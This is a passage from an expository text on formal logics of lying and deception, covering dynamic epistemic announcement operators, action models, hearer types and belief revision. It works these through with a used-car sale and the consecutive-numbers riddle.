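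The four kinds of deception are by lying, by bluffing, by truthful telling and by omission. A deception may or may not be intentional, whereas earlier intention was part of the dishonest act. Deception by truthful telling therefore doesn't need the elaborate conditions of HT. A drawback is that someone who passes on a mistake in good faith can count as a deceiver, but this also lets the theory trace false information from person to person. If the seller lies to a mechanic, who believes the lie and repeats it to b, then b's false belief originates with the seller, even though the seller never spoke to b.

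The theory loses some of the logic of belief in return, because it treats "b believes p at time t" as an atomic sentence, without possible worlds or accessibility relations. Principles that hold automatically in KD45, such as K, must be added as explicit rules, and the theory covers only the effects on b's beliefs that its rules specify.

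## How a lie changes what the hearer believes

Sakama's causal theory requires a rule for every belief that a lie produces. In dynamic epistemic logic, those beliefs follow from a single operation on a possible-worlds model. The operation turns a model of the buyer before the lie into one that shows his new beliefs, including his beliefs about what the seller believes. Logicians designed the operation for true statements that everyone trusts, and it needs a change to work for lies.

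### Why deleting worlds fails

Suppose the car is sound, so that w1 is the actual world, and b hears p from a source he trusts completely. He can then rule out every world where p is false. The standard logic of public announcements represents this by deleting w2 and all arrows to and from it. The buyer's only remaining arrow leads from w1 to itself, so B_b p holds.

Logicians write [!φ]ψ for "after the truthful announcement of φ, ψ holds". The rule for it is

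M, w ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, w ⊨ φ implies M|φ, w ⊨ ψ,

where M is the model before the announcement and M|φ is what remains after deleting every world where φ is false.

In the crashed-car example, w2 is the actual world. Deleting the worlds where p is false deletes w2, leaving no actual world at which to evaluate b's beliefs. Because the rule is an implication, [!φ]ψ is automatically true wherever φ is false. So at w2 both [!p]B_b p and [!p]¬B_b p are true, and neither formula gives any information about the buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the assumption that announcements are truthful, which means nobody can announce a falsehood.

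Deleting a different set of worlds would not give b a false belief either. In the car model, every world has an arrow to itself for each agent, and deletion never removes an arrow between two worlds that stay. Whichever worlds remain, b still considers the actual one possible, so he cannot believe anything false. Van Ditmarsch makes the general point that deleting worlds turns a model in which all beliefs are correct into another such model, whereas a lie inevitably introduces false beliefs.

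### Deleting arrows

The alternative is to keep every world and delete arrows. When b hears φ and accepts it, he keeps only the arrows that lead to worlds where φ is true. M^φ is the model after all the hearers have done this. In the car sale, leaving a out for now, b loses his arrows to w2 and keeps those to w1. The actual world w2 is still there, but b's only arrow from it leads to w1, so he believes p although p is false.

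For true announcements the two methods agree. After arrow deletion, no arrow leads to a world where φ is false, so nobody who starts from a φ-world and follows arrows will ever reach one. The leftover worlds therefore make no difference to which formulas are true at the actual world. This allows one operation to serve for truth and for lies:

M, w ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, w ⊨ φ implies M^φ, w ⊨ ψ

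M, w ⊨ [¡φ]ψ if and only if M, w ⊨ ¬φ implies M^φ, w ⊨ ψ

The formula [¡φ]ψ means "after the lie that φ, ψ holds". The two rules differ only in whether φ is true at the actual world.

Neither rule includes a speaker. Van Ditmarsch pictures the truthful announcements as the revelations of a benevolent god, and the lies as the work of a devil whose every statement is false. Both stand outside the model and can see which world is actual. Such a speaker believes that φ is false exactly when it is false, so a lie requires only the condition ¬φ. The devil cannot bluff, because he always has an opinion about whether φ is true.

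Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this version for lies in public life. They combine the two operators into a "manipulative update", in which the public accepts φ whether or not it is true. One of their examples is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which in 1993 used a fake citizens' group to cast doubt on a report about passive smoking.

### To the believer, the lie looks like the truth

The most informative principle about lies in this logic concerns belief:

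[¡φ]B_b ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_b [!φ]ψ)

On the left, b believes ψ after the lie that φ. On the right, if φ is false, b already believes that ψ would hold after a *truthful* announcement of φ. Van Ditmarsch explains that the lie appears to be the truth to a credulous person who believes it.

The principle follows from how the lie changes b's arrows. Suppose that φ is false at the actual world. After the lie, b's arrows lead to exactly those worlds he already considered possible where φ was true, so he believes ψ if and only if ψ holds at each of these worlds in the changed model. Since φ was true at these worlds, ψ holds there in the changed model exactly when [!φ]ψ was true there before the lie. At the other worlds he considered possible, φ was false, so [!φ]ψ was automatically true. Hence b believes ψ after the lie exactly when [!φ]ψ was true at every world he considered possible beforehand.

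The principle for truthful announcements is [!φ]B_b ψ ↔ (φ → B_b [!φ]ψ). The principle for lies also ends in B_b [!φ]ψ, so b's resulting beliefs do not depend on whether the speaker told the truth or lied.

The principle implies that every hearer believes every lie about a basic fact. For a basic sentence such as p, the formula [!p]p is always true, because announcing a fact about the car does not alter the car. Everybody therefore believes it, so by the principle [¡p]B_b p is true in every model. Van Ditmarsch defends this as a model of the successful lie, citing findings from psychology that people normally believe what others tell them and that detecting lies takes effort. A buyer who was already convinced of the crash "believes" p only in the sense that he loses all his arrows and believes everything, a difficulty discussed in the next section.

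### Putting the seller into the model

Unlike the devil, a car seller has beliefs that b can wonder about, and her lie should leave her own beliefs about the car unchanged. Logicians commonly represent "a truthfully says φ" as "the outsider truthfully announces that a believes φ". This works when the car is sound and a believes it is. The outsider announces B_a p, which holds only at w1, and b loses his arrows to w2. Then b believes p and believes that a believes p, and a's beliefs about the car stay the same.

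Treating a's lie as the outsider's lie that B_a p makes a's own beliefs inconsistent. The outsider can tell this lie at w2, because B_a p is false there. But B_a p holds only at w1, so the lie removes every arrow to w2, including a's own arrow from w2 to itself. That was her only arrow from w2, and by the rule for belief, an agent with no arrows believes everything. So a now believes p, her own lie, as well as ¬p.

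This is not an accident of the car model. Write ⊥ for a contradiction. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that [!φ]⊥ is equivalent to ¬φ, because a truthful announcement is impossible exactly when its content is false. Putting "a believes φ" into the principle about lies and belief, with a as the hearer, then gives

[¡B_a φ]B_a ⊥ ↔ (¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ).

The right-hand side is principle 5, negative introspection. So if a speaker satisfies principle 5, the outsider's lie that she believes φ always leaves her believing a contradiction, because she, unlike the other hearers, is bound to notice that the announcement is false.

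Van Ditmarsch's solution is to treat the speaker and the hearer differently. When a says φ:

- a keeps all her arrows;
- b keeps only his arrows to worlds where a believes φ.

The model changes in this way whether a is truthful, lying or bluffing, and only the condition at the actual world differs. For [!_a φ]ψ, where the subscript names the speaker, the condition is B_a φ, and for the lie [¡_a φ]ψ it is B_a ¬φ. Each formula with a lie in it is then equivalent to another in which a simpler formula follows the announcement:

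| After a's lie that φ | Equivalent to |
|---|---|
| [¡_a φ]q, for a basic sentence q | B_a ¬φ → q |
| [¡_a φ]¬ψ | B_a ¬φ → ¬[¡_a φ]ψ |
| [¡_a φ](ψ ∧ χ) | [¡_a φ]ψ ∧ [¡_a φ]χ |
| [¡_a φ]B_b ψ | B_a ¬φ → B_b [!_a φ]ψ |
| [¡_a φ]B_a ψ | B_a ¬φ → B_a [¡_a φ]ψ |

In the last two rows, the hearer believes whatever he thinks would follow from a truthful statement, and the liar believes whatever she thinks would follow from a lie.

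An omniscient speaker, such as God or the devil, is a special case in this logic. The model represents such a speaker as an agent whose only arrow from each world leads back to that world. This agent believes exactly what is true, so its lies are exactly its false announcements.

### The car sale worked through

At w2 the seller believes ¬p, so she meets the condition for lying that p. B_a p holds at w1 and fails at w2, so b loses both of his arrows to w2:

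| From | a's arrows lead to | b's arrows before the lie | b's arrows after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (p true) | w1 | w1 and w2 | w1 |
| w2 (p false, actual) | w2 | w1 and w2 | w1 |

These formulas now hold at w2:

- B_b p. His only arrow leads to w1, where the car has never been in an accident.
- B_b B_a p. At w1, a's only arrow leads to w1, so she believes p there.
- B_a ¬p. Her arrow from w2 still leads to w2.
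- B_a B_b p. The only world she considers possible is w2, where b now believes p, so she believes that her lie has worked.

The model still satisfies KD45, but T now fails for b. He also thinks that he and the seller agree about the car, that she thinks so too, and so on without end.

Before the lie, a did not believe that b believed p, but she believed that he would if she lied. Both ¬B_a B_b p and B_a [¡_a p]B_b p are true at w2 in the original model. BIC could not express this combination, so the formulas for its maxims of dishonesty were empty. An operator for what holds after the lie allows at least the "if" part of such a maxim to mean what Sakama and colleagues intended.

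The rows of the table on lies also show what b's belief in p depends on:

1. [¡_a p]B_b p is equivalent to B_a ¬p → B_b [!_a p]p, by the row for the hearer.
2. [!_a p]p is equivalent to B_a p → p, by the truthful counterpart of the row for basic sentences.
3. So [¡_a p]B_b p is equivalent to B_a ¬p → B_b (B_a p → p).

The lie convinces b of p exactly when he thinks that if a believes the car is sound, then it is. He does think so in the car model, because her opinion is correct in both worlds he considers possible. Suppose he also considers possible a world x where the car has crashed but a believes that it hasn't. B_a p is true at x, so the lie doesn't remove his arrow to x. He then believes that a believes p, without believing p himself. This can't happen in the devil's version of the logic, since the devil is never mistaken.

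The crime boss's lie to the undercover agent fits this pattern. The agent knows the statement is false but thinks the boss might believe it. Afterward he still thinks it is false, but he now wrongly believes that the boss thinks it is true. BIC needed a separate definition, LIE^B, for a liar with this aim. Here the same operation covers both the boss and the car seller, and the two cases differ because their hearers held different beliefs beforehand.

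Van Ditmarsch suggests a condition for successful lying that he thinks may be the strongest. The speaker believes ¬p, the hearer considers p possible, and the two commonly believe that she has an opinion about p and he has none. A buyer who considers x possible can meet this condition, because a has an opinion at x, though a wrong one. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the buyer will believe p. The buyer also needs to believe that a's opinion is reliable.

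### Reduction and completeness

The three steps that turned [¡_a p]B_b p into B_a ¬p → B_b (B_a p → p) illustrate a general method. Each row of the table on lies replaces a formula with one in which the operator applies to something simpler, and there are similar rows for truthful statements and bluffs. Applying these rows repeatedly moves the operators inwards until they reach basic sentences and disappear. So every formula about what someone will believe after a lie is equivalent to a formula about what people believe now.

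Logicians use this rewriting to prove that their axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all the relevant models has a proof. Suppose that F contains announcements and is true in all these models. The rewriting turns F into a formula F° without announcements. Each step preserves truth, so F° is also true in all these models. The axioms for ordinary belief are already known to be complete, so F° has a proof. The rewriting steps are themselves axioms, so they turn a proof of F° into a proof of F.

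The proof works for K45, the logic of belief without principle D. It does not work for KD45, because an announcement can leave a hearer with no arrows, and the resulting model is no longer a KD45 model. Van Ditmarsch also claims completeness for the class of all Kripke models, but the axiom in the row for the speaker fails there because it needs principle 4. Without that principle, a can believe ¬φ without believing that she believes it, so she may consider possible a world where the condition for lying does not hold. At that world [¡_a φ]ψ is true whatever ψ is, so the right-hand side of the axiom can be true when the left-hand side is false.

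Reduction also shows that the announcement operators add nothing to what one can express about a situation. But Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that their logic, unlike the logic of truthful announcements, has an operation that turns a model of correct beliefs into a model with a false one.

The method fails once the language includes an operator for common belief, which is needed to express the buyer's belief that he and the seller now commonly believe p. Even truthful public announcements then have no reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "after the announcement of p, it is common knowledge that q", which has no equivalent in the language of individual knowledge and announcements. Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck and Barteld Kooi restored reduction in 2006 with a more general operator, for what is common knowledge relative to an assumption.

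### Action models

In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced a more flexible tool, the action model, which resembles a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to happen, and arrows show which events each agent thinks may have happened.

For a's lie that p, two events are enough:

| Event | Precondition | a's arrow leads to | b's arrow leads to |
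|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (actual) | B_a ¬p | Lie | Honest statement |
| Honest statement | B_a p | Honest statement | Honest statement |

Applying the action model pairs each world with each event whose precondition holds there. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another when the agent has an arrow from the first world to the second and from the first event to the second. In the car sale, the only pairs are (w2, lie) and (w1, honest statement). From (w2, lie), a's arrow leads back to the same pair and b's leads to (w1, honest statement). The result is the same model that arrow deletion produced.

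Van Ditmarsch and colleagues begin with an action model that fails because the actual event's precondition is the false content of the lie. The actual world does not satisfy this precondition, so it cannot be paired with the actual event, and the updated model has no actual world, just as when one deletes worlds. The lie's precondition must therefore be true when the liar speaks.

Changing b's arrows produces other kinds of hearer. Suppose b assumes that sellers say whatever suits them, so he has arrows from each event to both events. He then has arrows from each pair to both pairs, and is as uncertain about the car as he was before a said anything. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain their two treatments of lying by a difference of this kind. In public discourse, people usually assume that others follow the rule "only speak the truth", so a lie misleads them, but players of Liar's Dice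 do not assume this.

Action models can also represent events that only some people notice. Suppose that neither a nor b has any opinion about the car, and that each knows this about the other. The garage then phones a privately to say that the car has been in an accident. The phone call is the actual event. It has precondition ¬p, and a's arrow leads from it back to itself. b's arrow leads from it to a second event, in which nothing happens and whose precondition is always true. Afterwards, a believes that the car has crashed. b's beliefs are unchanged, but b's belief that a has no opinion is now false.

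The added generality makes it harder to check whether a formula holds in a given model. This takes polynomial time for public announcements, but with action models the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known.

### What the operation leaves out

The operation does not depend on the speaker's intention, so the buyer believes the winking seller as if she had not winked. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that intention could be represented by a second set of arrows for each agent's preferences. That would make it possible to exclude the winking seller from the liars, but it would not by itself change the buyer's response, because his new arrows depend only on what the seller believes in each world.

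The model also keeps no record of past lies. After the car sale, it contains only the agents' current beliefs. A buyer may catch a in a lie, and may even come to believe that she lied, but he applies the same rule to her next statement as to the first. Van Ditmarsch proposes models that include histories of past actions, so that agents could change their strategies according to how many lies they have detected or suspected.

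He also assumes that messages arrive instantly and intact. If b mishears a truthful "it has been in an accident" as "it has never been in an accident", an action model can represent the mistake with an arrow for b from the statement a made to the one he thinks she made. But the arrow would be the same if she had meant him to mishear. Beliefs in these models also don't come in degrees, so a second witness who repeats the seller's claim adds nothing to a belief that b already has, although in practice buyers trust a claim more when several people make it.

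### Lying or false information

This logic, with god and the devil as speakers, is a logic of false information. It defines a lie as a false announcement that the audience believes, so an honest mistake in a newspaper that everybody trusts satisfies the same formula. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues admit that by modelling a lie in this way they "have left out the liar".

The version with a speaker in the model comes closer to lying. At the world u, where the seller has mixed up the papers, the devil cannot lie that p because p is true. But a can, because B_a ¬p holds, and afterwards b is wrong only about what a thinks, as Augustine observed. A lie requires B_a ¬p, and b keeps only arrows to worlds where B_a p holds, so a lie about a basic sentence leaves every hearer falsely believing that the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. A bluff about a basic sentence has the same effect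 but an honest mistake does not, so this logic, unlike the logic of false announcements, distinguishes insincere speakers from mistaken ones.

Unlike BIC, which has the operator C_ab, the logic of announcements can express what would hold after a lie but still has no formula that is true exactly when a is lying. Van Ditmarsch says that it therefore cannot distinguish a's lie to b from a non-public event that the two observe differently. For example, b might overhear a recording in which a truthfully describes another car, and think she means this one, while a watches and sees his mistake. He now believes p and believes that she does too, but she still believes ¬p and knows that he has been misled. Her lie would have produced the same model, but she hasn't said anything to him. To tell the two cases apart, the logic would need an operator for agency, like the E_a in the definitions of deception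 by Firozabadi and colleagues. Van Ditmarsch mentions logics with more explicit agency, such as STIT ("seeing to it that").

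## Hearers who already believe the opposite

The seller's lie worked because b had no opinion about the car. Suppose instead that, before she speaks, he finds a garage bill for bodywork and concludes the car has been in an accident. He also assumes that a knows her own car's history. In the two-world model, his arrows from both worlds now lead to w2, the actual world, where p is false and a believes it is false. Then a tells him that the car has never been in an accident.

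A hearer who accepts a's statement keeps only his arrows to worlds where she believes it. She believes p only at w1, and none of b's arrows lead there:

| From | a's arrows lead to | b's arrows before the lie | b's arrows after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (p true) | w1 | w2 | none |
| w2 (p false, actual) | w2 | w2 | none |

Because b has no arrows left, he believes every proposition, including both that the car has crashed and that it hasn't. Principle D fails for him, so the model is not a KD45 model, although K, 4 and 5 still hold. Van Ditmarsch points out that the logic stays consistent, since B_b ⊥ only means that b has no arrows.

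True statements can have the same effect. Smets's lecture slides *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, based on joint lectures with Alexandru Baltag, describe a referee, Charles, who secretly looks at a covered coin and sees heads. Alice is sure that he doesn't know which side is up. When he truthfully tells her that he knows it is heads, she loses all her arrows and, as Smets puts it, "gets crazy". Guillaume Aucher called sentences that do this to a hearer "crazy formulas" and defined them so that one could avoid them.

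Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of hearer by how they respond to a statement that contradicts their beliefs. The first accepts it and ends up with inconsistent beliefs, the second rejects it, and the third accepts it and gives up the beliefs that conflict with it.

### The credulous hearer

The table above describes the credulous hearer, who never regains consistent beliefs because accepting a statement only deletes arrows. If a later confesses, b has no arrows left to delete and goes on believing everything.

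When the speaker is part of the model, this doesn't always happen. Suppose b also considers possible the world x from the previous section, where the car has crashed but a believes that it hasn't. He then concludes, like the undercover agent, that she has made an honest mistake. Van Ditmarsch calls such a hearer charitable, since he doesn't consider that she might be lying. In general, a's lie that p leaves a credulous b without arrows exactly when he was already sure that she didn't believe p. When the speaker is the all-knowing outsider, b loses his arrows if he was already sure of ¬p.

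### The sceptical hearer

If the sceptical hearer considers the statement possible, he accepts it as the credulous hearer would. Otherwise he rejects it. Van Ditmarsch takes this rule from earlier work, including a proposal by Steiner. If b is the only hearer and rejects a statement from the outsider, his beliefs don't change.

Steiner compared the sceptic to someone who gets a phone call with unwelcome news, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up before the caller can repeat it. Van Ditmarsch thinks the comparison is slightly inaccurate, because Steiner's speaker is an outsider who knows whether the hearer will find the message believable, whereas a real caller who is told the line is bad can't tell whether the hearer would have accepted the news.

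For a speaker inside the model, van Ditmarsch therefore uses a larger action model. Truthful statements, lies and bluffs each come in a version that b finds believable and a version that he doesn't, and a cannot tell from the act of speaking which version has occurred. When b rejects a statement, he considers it possible that it was truthful, a lie or a bluff. In the car sale, he still believes ¬p and, because he is sure that a does too, correctly concludes that she is lying. If he also considers x possible, he can't tell whether she is lying or mistaken, which makes him more suspicious than the charitable hearer.

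The seller, too, may be left in doubt about whether her lie worked. Suppose she doesn't know whether b has seen the bill. She then considers two situations possible, one where he believes ¬p and one where he has no opinion. After the lie, he still believes ¬p in the first and believes p in the second.

The rule doesn't always keep the sceptic consistent. Suppose b has no opinion about the car but is certain that a thinks it has crashed. He considers p possible, so he accepts her statement and keeps only arrows to worlds where she believes p. There are none, so his beliefs become inconsistent, as the credulous hearer's do. Van Ditmarsch's test concerns b's view of the car, but accepting her statement also changes his view of her. Testing whether he thinks she might believe p (¬B_b ¬B_a p) would prevent this.

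When there are several hearers, one who rejects a statement can still change his beliefs about the others. Suppose the outsider announces p to b and b's brother, and b thinks that his brother may have no opinion about the car. b doesn't believe the announcement, but he now considers it possible that his brother does. For two sceptics, van Ditmarsch needs an action model with seven events to cover who finds the announcement believable and whether it is true.

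### The revising hearer

Van Ditmarsch considers inconsistency too strong a reaction and permanent refusal too weak. His third hearer accepts the statement and gives up some earlier belief to stay consistent, though logic alone doesn't determine which one. The buyer believes that the bill is for this car and for repairs after a collision. Together these beliefs imply that the car has been in an accident, so if he accepts p, he has to give up at least one of them.

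Belief revision theory studies such choices. Its standard version is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Dynamic epistemic logicians brought belief revision into possible-worlds models by ranking the worlds. In a plausibility model, each agent ranks the worlds she hasn't ruled out from most to least plausible, and she believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones.

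Let r be "the bill is for this car". Three worlds are enough for b, whose ranking before the lie is:

| b's ranking | World | The car | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w2 (actual) | Crashed | For this car, after a collision |
| 2 | w3 | Sound | For another car, after a collision |
| 3 | w4 | Sound | For this car, to treat rust |

His present beliefs depend only on w2, so he believes ¬p and r. The lower ranks determine how he would change his mind, which conditional belief expresses. B_b^θ ψ, "b believes ψ given θ", is true when ψ holds in the most plausible of the θ-worlds that b hasn't ruled out. The most plausible p-world is w3, so B_b^p ¬r holds. If he came to think that the car was sound, he would conclude that the bill belonged to some other car.

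Smets describes two ways of revising after the statement that p:

- In a radical upgrade, every p-world moves above every ¬p-world, and the order within each group stays the same. The new ranking is w3, w4, w2.
- In a conservative upgrade, only the most plausible p-world moves to the top. The new ranking is w3, w2, w4.

Either way w3 comes first, so b believes that the car is sound and that the garage put the wrong bill in it. He has been deceived and his beliefs are consistent. If he then finds that the registration number on the bill matches the car's, this rules out w3, and the two rankings lead to different beliefs. After a radical upgrade w4 is next, so he still believes that the car has never been in an accident and decides that the bill was for rust. After a conservative upgrade w2 is next, and he goes back to believing in the accident.

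According to Smets, a hearer should delete the worlds where a statement is false if its source is infallible, use a radical upgrade if he strongly believes the source, and use a conservative upgrade if he barely trusts it. A hearer strongly believes p when he hasn't ruled p out and ranks every p-world as more plausible than every ¬p-world. He then keeps believing p until he learns something that contradicts it. Smets compares this to the presumption of innocence in a trial.

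For facts about the car, the same law holds for both upgrades. Unless b knows that p is false, he believes ψ after the lie exactly when he believed ψ given p before it. His plain beliefs are therefore not enough to predict his reaction. A buyer who ranked w4 above w3 would begin with the same beliefs about the car and the bill, but the lie would lead him to think of rust. Baltag and Smets's *The Logic of Conditional Doxastic Actions* (2008) gives general laws for conditional beliefs after an action, which extend the method of reduction to hearers like these.

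### Knowledge that a lie cannot overturn

In the strict sense used in these models, an agent knows φ when φ is true in every world that she hasn't ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an equivalent definition, in which agent a knows φ when she would believe a contradiction conditional on ¬φ. If b had watched the car crash, he would have no p-worlds to promote, so the seller's statement would not change his ranking.

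This kind of knowledge satisfies principle 5, and agents believe whatever they know. By Voorbraak's result, nobody in these models can wrongly believe that he knows something. The deceived buyer believes p but is aware that he doesn't know it, because he still considers w2 possible.

Baltag and Smets, in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (first published in 2008), add a weaker notion called safe belief, which doesn't satisfy principle 5. An agent safely believes φ at a world when φ is true there and in every world she considers at least as plausible. After a radical upgrade, b believes p but not safely, since p is false at w2. The belief is safe at w3, the world he considers most plausible, so he wrongly believes that he safely believes p. Safe belief can represent a victim who thinks he has more than mere opinion.

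### Ranking honesty above lying

The upgrades so far concern only the car, but b also has to judge whether a is lying. Baltag and Smets rank events as well as worlds by plausibility. For a statement from a trusted source, they use one event in which the statement is true and another in which it is false, and the hearer considers the first more plausible. Van Ditmarsch applies their method to a speaker inside the model, using the events of truth-telling and lying from the earlier action model. He also includes bluffing, which can't occur in this example because a always has an opinion. The speaker knows which event is happening. The hearer doesn't, but considers truth-telling more plausible.

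As before, each world combines with the events possible there. Baltag and Smets rank the resulting pairs by their Action-Priority Rule:

1. If b ranks one event above the other, he ranks the pairs in the same order, whatever he thought of the worlds.
2. If he ranks the events equally, he ranks the pairs as he ranked the worlds.

Suppose a's opinion about the car is correct in all three worlds. Then only truth-telling is possible at w3 and w4, and only lying at w2. By the first clause, b's new ranking is (w3, truth), (w4, truth), (w2, lie). The worlds are in the same order as after a radical upgrade, and b also believes that a was sincere.

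The possibility that she lied remains, ranked as the least plausible. If b later sees a photograph of the wrecked car, he rules out w3 and w4, leaving only (w2, lie), so he believes that the car crashed and that she lied. A hearer who had deleted arrows would have none left at this point. Smets has a similar example, in which two children with muddy hair secretly tell each other that they are dirty and then announce that they know it. A third child, whose beliefs would have become inconsistent under the older rule, realises that the others have cheated.

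Other rankings of the two events produce other hearers:

| b's ranking of the events | b has seen the bill | b had no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth above lying | Believes p and that she was truthful | Believes p and that she was truthful |
| Equal | Believes ¬p and that she lied | Still has no opinion |
| Lying above truth | Believes ¬p and that she lied | Believes ¬p and that she lied |

The last row describes Augustine's traveller, who hears from a man he distrusts that there are no robbers on the road and concludes that there are.

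Baltag and Smets give events priority because, they argue, an agent's beliefs about what is happening now should revise her past beliefs, and not the other way round. This argument fits the photograph case better than the seller case. The bill is a reason to suspect that the seller is lying, but the first clause gives it no weight against her word, however much more plausible b thought w2 than w3, and the second gives her word no weight against the bill. Aucher's earlier version measures plausibility in numbers, which could allow b to weigh the two against each other, but Baltag and Smets chose to avoid that arithmetic.

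### Saying p, then not-p, then p

In the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch uses as an example, nobody but the main character, Mark, has ever thought of lying. He announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him every time. A bank clerk whose screen shows that Mark has $300 believes him when he says he has $800, and apologises for the error.

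Suppose the seller says p, then ¬p, then p again. The entries below are what b believes about the car after each statement:

| Hearer | At the start | After "p" | After "not-p" | After "p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | No opinion | p | Everything | Everything |
| Credulous | ¬p | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Sceptical | No opinion | p | p | p |
| Sceptical | ¬p | ¬p | ¬p | ¬p |
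| Revising | Either | p | ¬p | p |

The people in the film are revising hearers, since credulous ones would have inconsistent beliefs from the second statement on. But they also believe things that a revising hearer would reject. Mark tells his friends in a café that he has only one arm, while gesturing with both, and they commiserate. A revising hearer who can see both arms has ruled out every world where Mark has only one, and so would not believe him.

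After the first statement, the sceptic who started with no opinion believes that the car is sound and that *a* thinks so too. When she says that it has crashed, which is the only time she tells the truth, he rejects this and concludes that she is lying.

The revising hearer changes his mind about her past statements as well as about the car. Baltag and Smets remark that an agent may later revise a belief about what an earlier action was. After the second statement, b's most plausible world is w2, where a lied first and is truthful now. After the third, it is w3, where her first and third statements were truthful and the second was a lie. His ranking of the worlds is then the same as it was after the first statement. By this point, she has lied at least once in every world he hasn't ruled out, provided she has held the same opinion throughout. He still ranks truth above lying the next time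 she speaks, because the rule doesn't connect that ranking to what he has learned about her.

### A sceptic who believed a lie first

Suppose b starts with no opinion, believes the seller, and then asks an honest mechanic, who tells him the car has been in an accident. If b is sceptical, he rejects this because he already believes p. If he also assumes that mechanics can recognise a repaired car, he believes the mechanic thinks the car is sound and concludes that the mechanic is lying. Rejecting whatever contradicts his beliefs keeps them consistent, but it also stops him from correcting the first lie he accepted. The sceptic is close to the "dogmatic" agents that Baltag and Smets set aside, who won't revise a belief that isn't knowledge even when the facts contradict it.

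A credulous b's beliefs become inconsistent when the mechanic speaks. A revising b believes the mechanic and correctly concludes that the seller lied, but he believes the seller again if she repeats her claim. Whether the sceptic and the revising hearer are right about the car depends on the order in which the seller and the mechanic speak. If the mechanic had spoken first, the sceptic would have been right and the revising hearer wrong.

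The modeller can give b different attitudes to different speakers. In another version of Smets's example, an older sister announces that at least one of two children is dirty. One child trusts her highly, and the other always ignores her because he assumes that she makes things up. The description of the event includes this difference, and both children know about it. Similarly, the modeller could stipulate that b ranks truth above lying for the mechanic and the two equally for the seller, and b would then end up with the correct belief about the car whoever spoke first. But b might treat them differently because the seller earns money if he believes her, or because the mechanic has been right about his last three cars. The model contains neither fact, and none of the three hearers would react to them if it did.

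## Lies about beliefs, and lies that become true

The seller can't change whether the car has been in an accident by what she says, but she can change what b believes. A statement about b's beliefs may therefore become true or false because she makes it.

### Lying with Moore's sentence

Suppose b has no opinion about the car and a tells him, "You don't realise that this car has never been in an accident." This is Moore's sentence, p ∧ ¬B_b p, and a is lying because she believes ¬p. In the two-world model the sentence is true at w1, where p is true and b doesn't believe it, and false at w2. So a believes it only at w1. As when she told him plainly that p, b keeps only his arrows to w1, so he now believes p.

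As in van Ditmarsch's example about rain in Seville, the listener does not believe the whole sentence. Yet he hasn't rejected the speaker's statement, because he thinks it was true until she made it. A test of success for all lies could therefore be whether b believes that the statement was true when a made it, but this logic has no past tense to express that.

Moore's sentence can also be a lie because of its second half. Van Ditmarsch imagines two people who both know about a colleague's divorce but have never discussed it. One raises the subject by saying "You may not know that X is having a divorce", although she is sure the other knows. A credulous hearer would end up with inconsistent beliefs, since he is certain of what he believes, but a real hearer would recognise that she was being tactful. Van Ditmarsch wonders whether lies about beliefs are generally more innocent than lies about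 facts, but the car sale suggests that they aren't. If a says "I don't know of any accidents", she lies only about her own beliefs. But ¬B_a ¬p is true at w1 and false at w2, so b loses his arrows to w2 and believes p, as he would if she had lied about the car itself.

Statements about the speaker's own beliefs also make it harder to distinguish lying from bluffing. A seller who has no idea whether a car has been in an accident is bluffing if she says "it has never been in an accident", but lying if she says "I believe it has never been in an accident". Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both statements bluffs. For an agent who satisfies principles 4 and 5, believing B_a p amounts to believing p, so he replaces "I believe that p" with p before classifying it. The drawback is that a speaker can then bluff by saying something she is certain is false.

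### The consecutive-numbers riddle

Someone whispers a natural number to Anne and another to Bill. Both know that the numbers are one apart and that the smallest possible number is 0. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. The riddle, which goes back to 1953, asks how the following truthful conversation is possible. The table shows what each thinks the other's number may be after each remark:

| Remark | Anne thinks Bill has | Bill thinks Anne has |
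|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne: "I do not know your number" | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Bill: "I do not know your number" | 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne: "I know your number" | 3 | 2 |
| Bill: "I know your number" | 3 | 2 |

Anne's first remark shows that she doesn't have 0, because with 0 she would know that Bill has 1. Neither of them thought she might have 0, so their guesses don't change. But if Bill had 1, he would have been choosing between 0 and 2, and he would now know that she has 2. So when he says he doesn't know, Anne rules out 1. Her announcement that she knows then lets Bill rule out 4, since with 4 she would still be choosing between 3 and 5.

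Now suppose that Bill lies at his first turn:

| Remark | Anne thinks Bill has | Bill thinks Anne has |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne, truthfully: "I do not know your number" | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Bill, lying: "I know your number" | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne, mistakenly: "I know your number" | 1 | 2 |

After Anne's first remark, Bill would know her number only if he had 1. She believes his claim to know it, concludes that he has 1 and says that she knows his number. Bill can tell that this is an honest mistake. He also learns from it that she has 2, because with 4 she would have realised that he could not know her number, whether he had 3 or 5. He now knows her number, so his lie has become true. Anne still wrongly thinks he has 1, which is the only reason she believes he knows her number.

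Bill's last inference depends on what kind of hearer Anne is. If she had 4 and were credulous, his lie would leave her with no arrows. She would then believe everything, including that Bill has 1, so she could "truthfully" say that she knew his number. Her remark would therefore not rule out 4. Bill can conclude that she has 2 only if he thinks that she would have rejected his statement if she had 4, as a sceptical hearer would.

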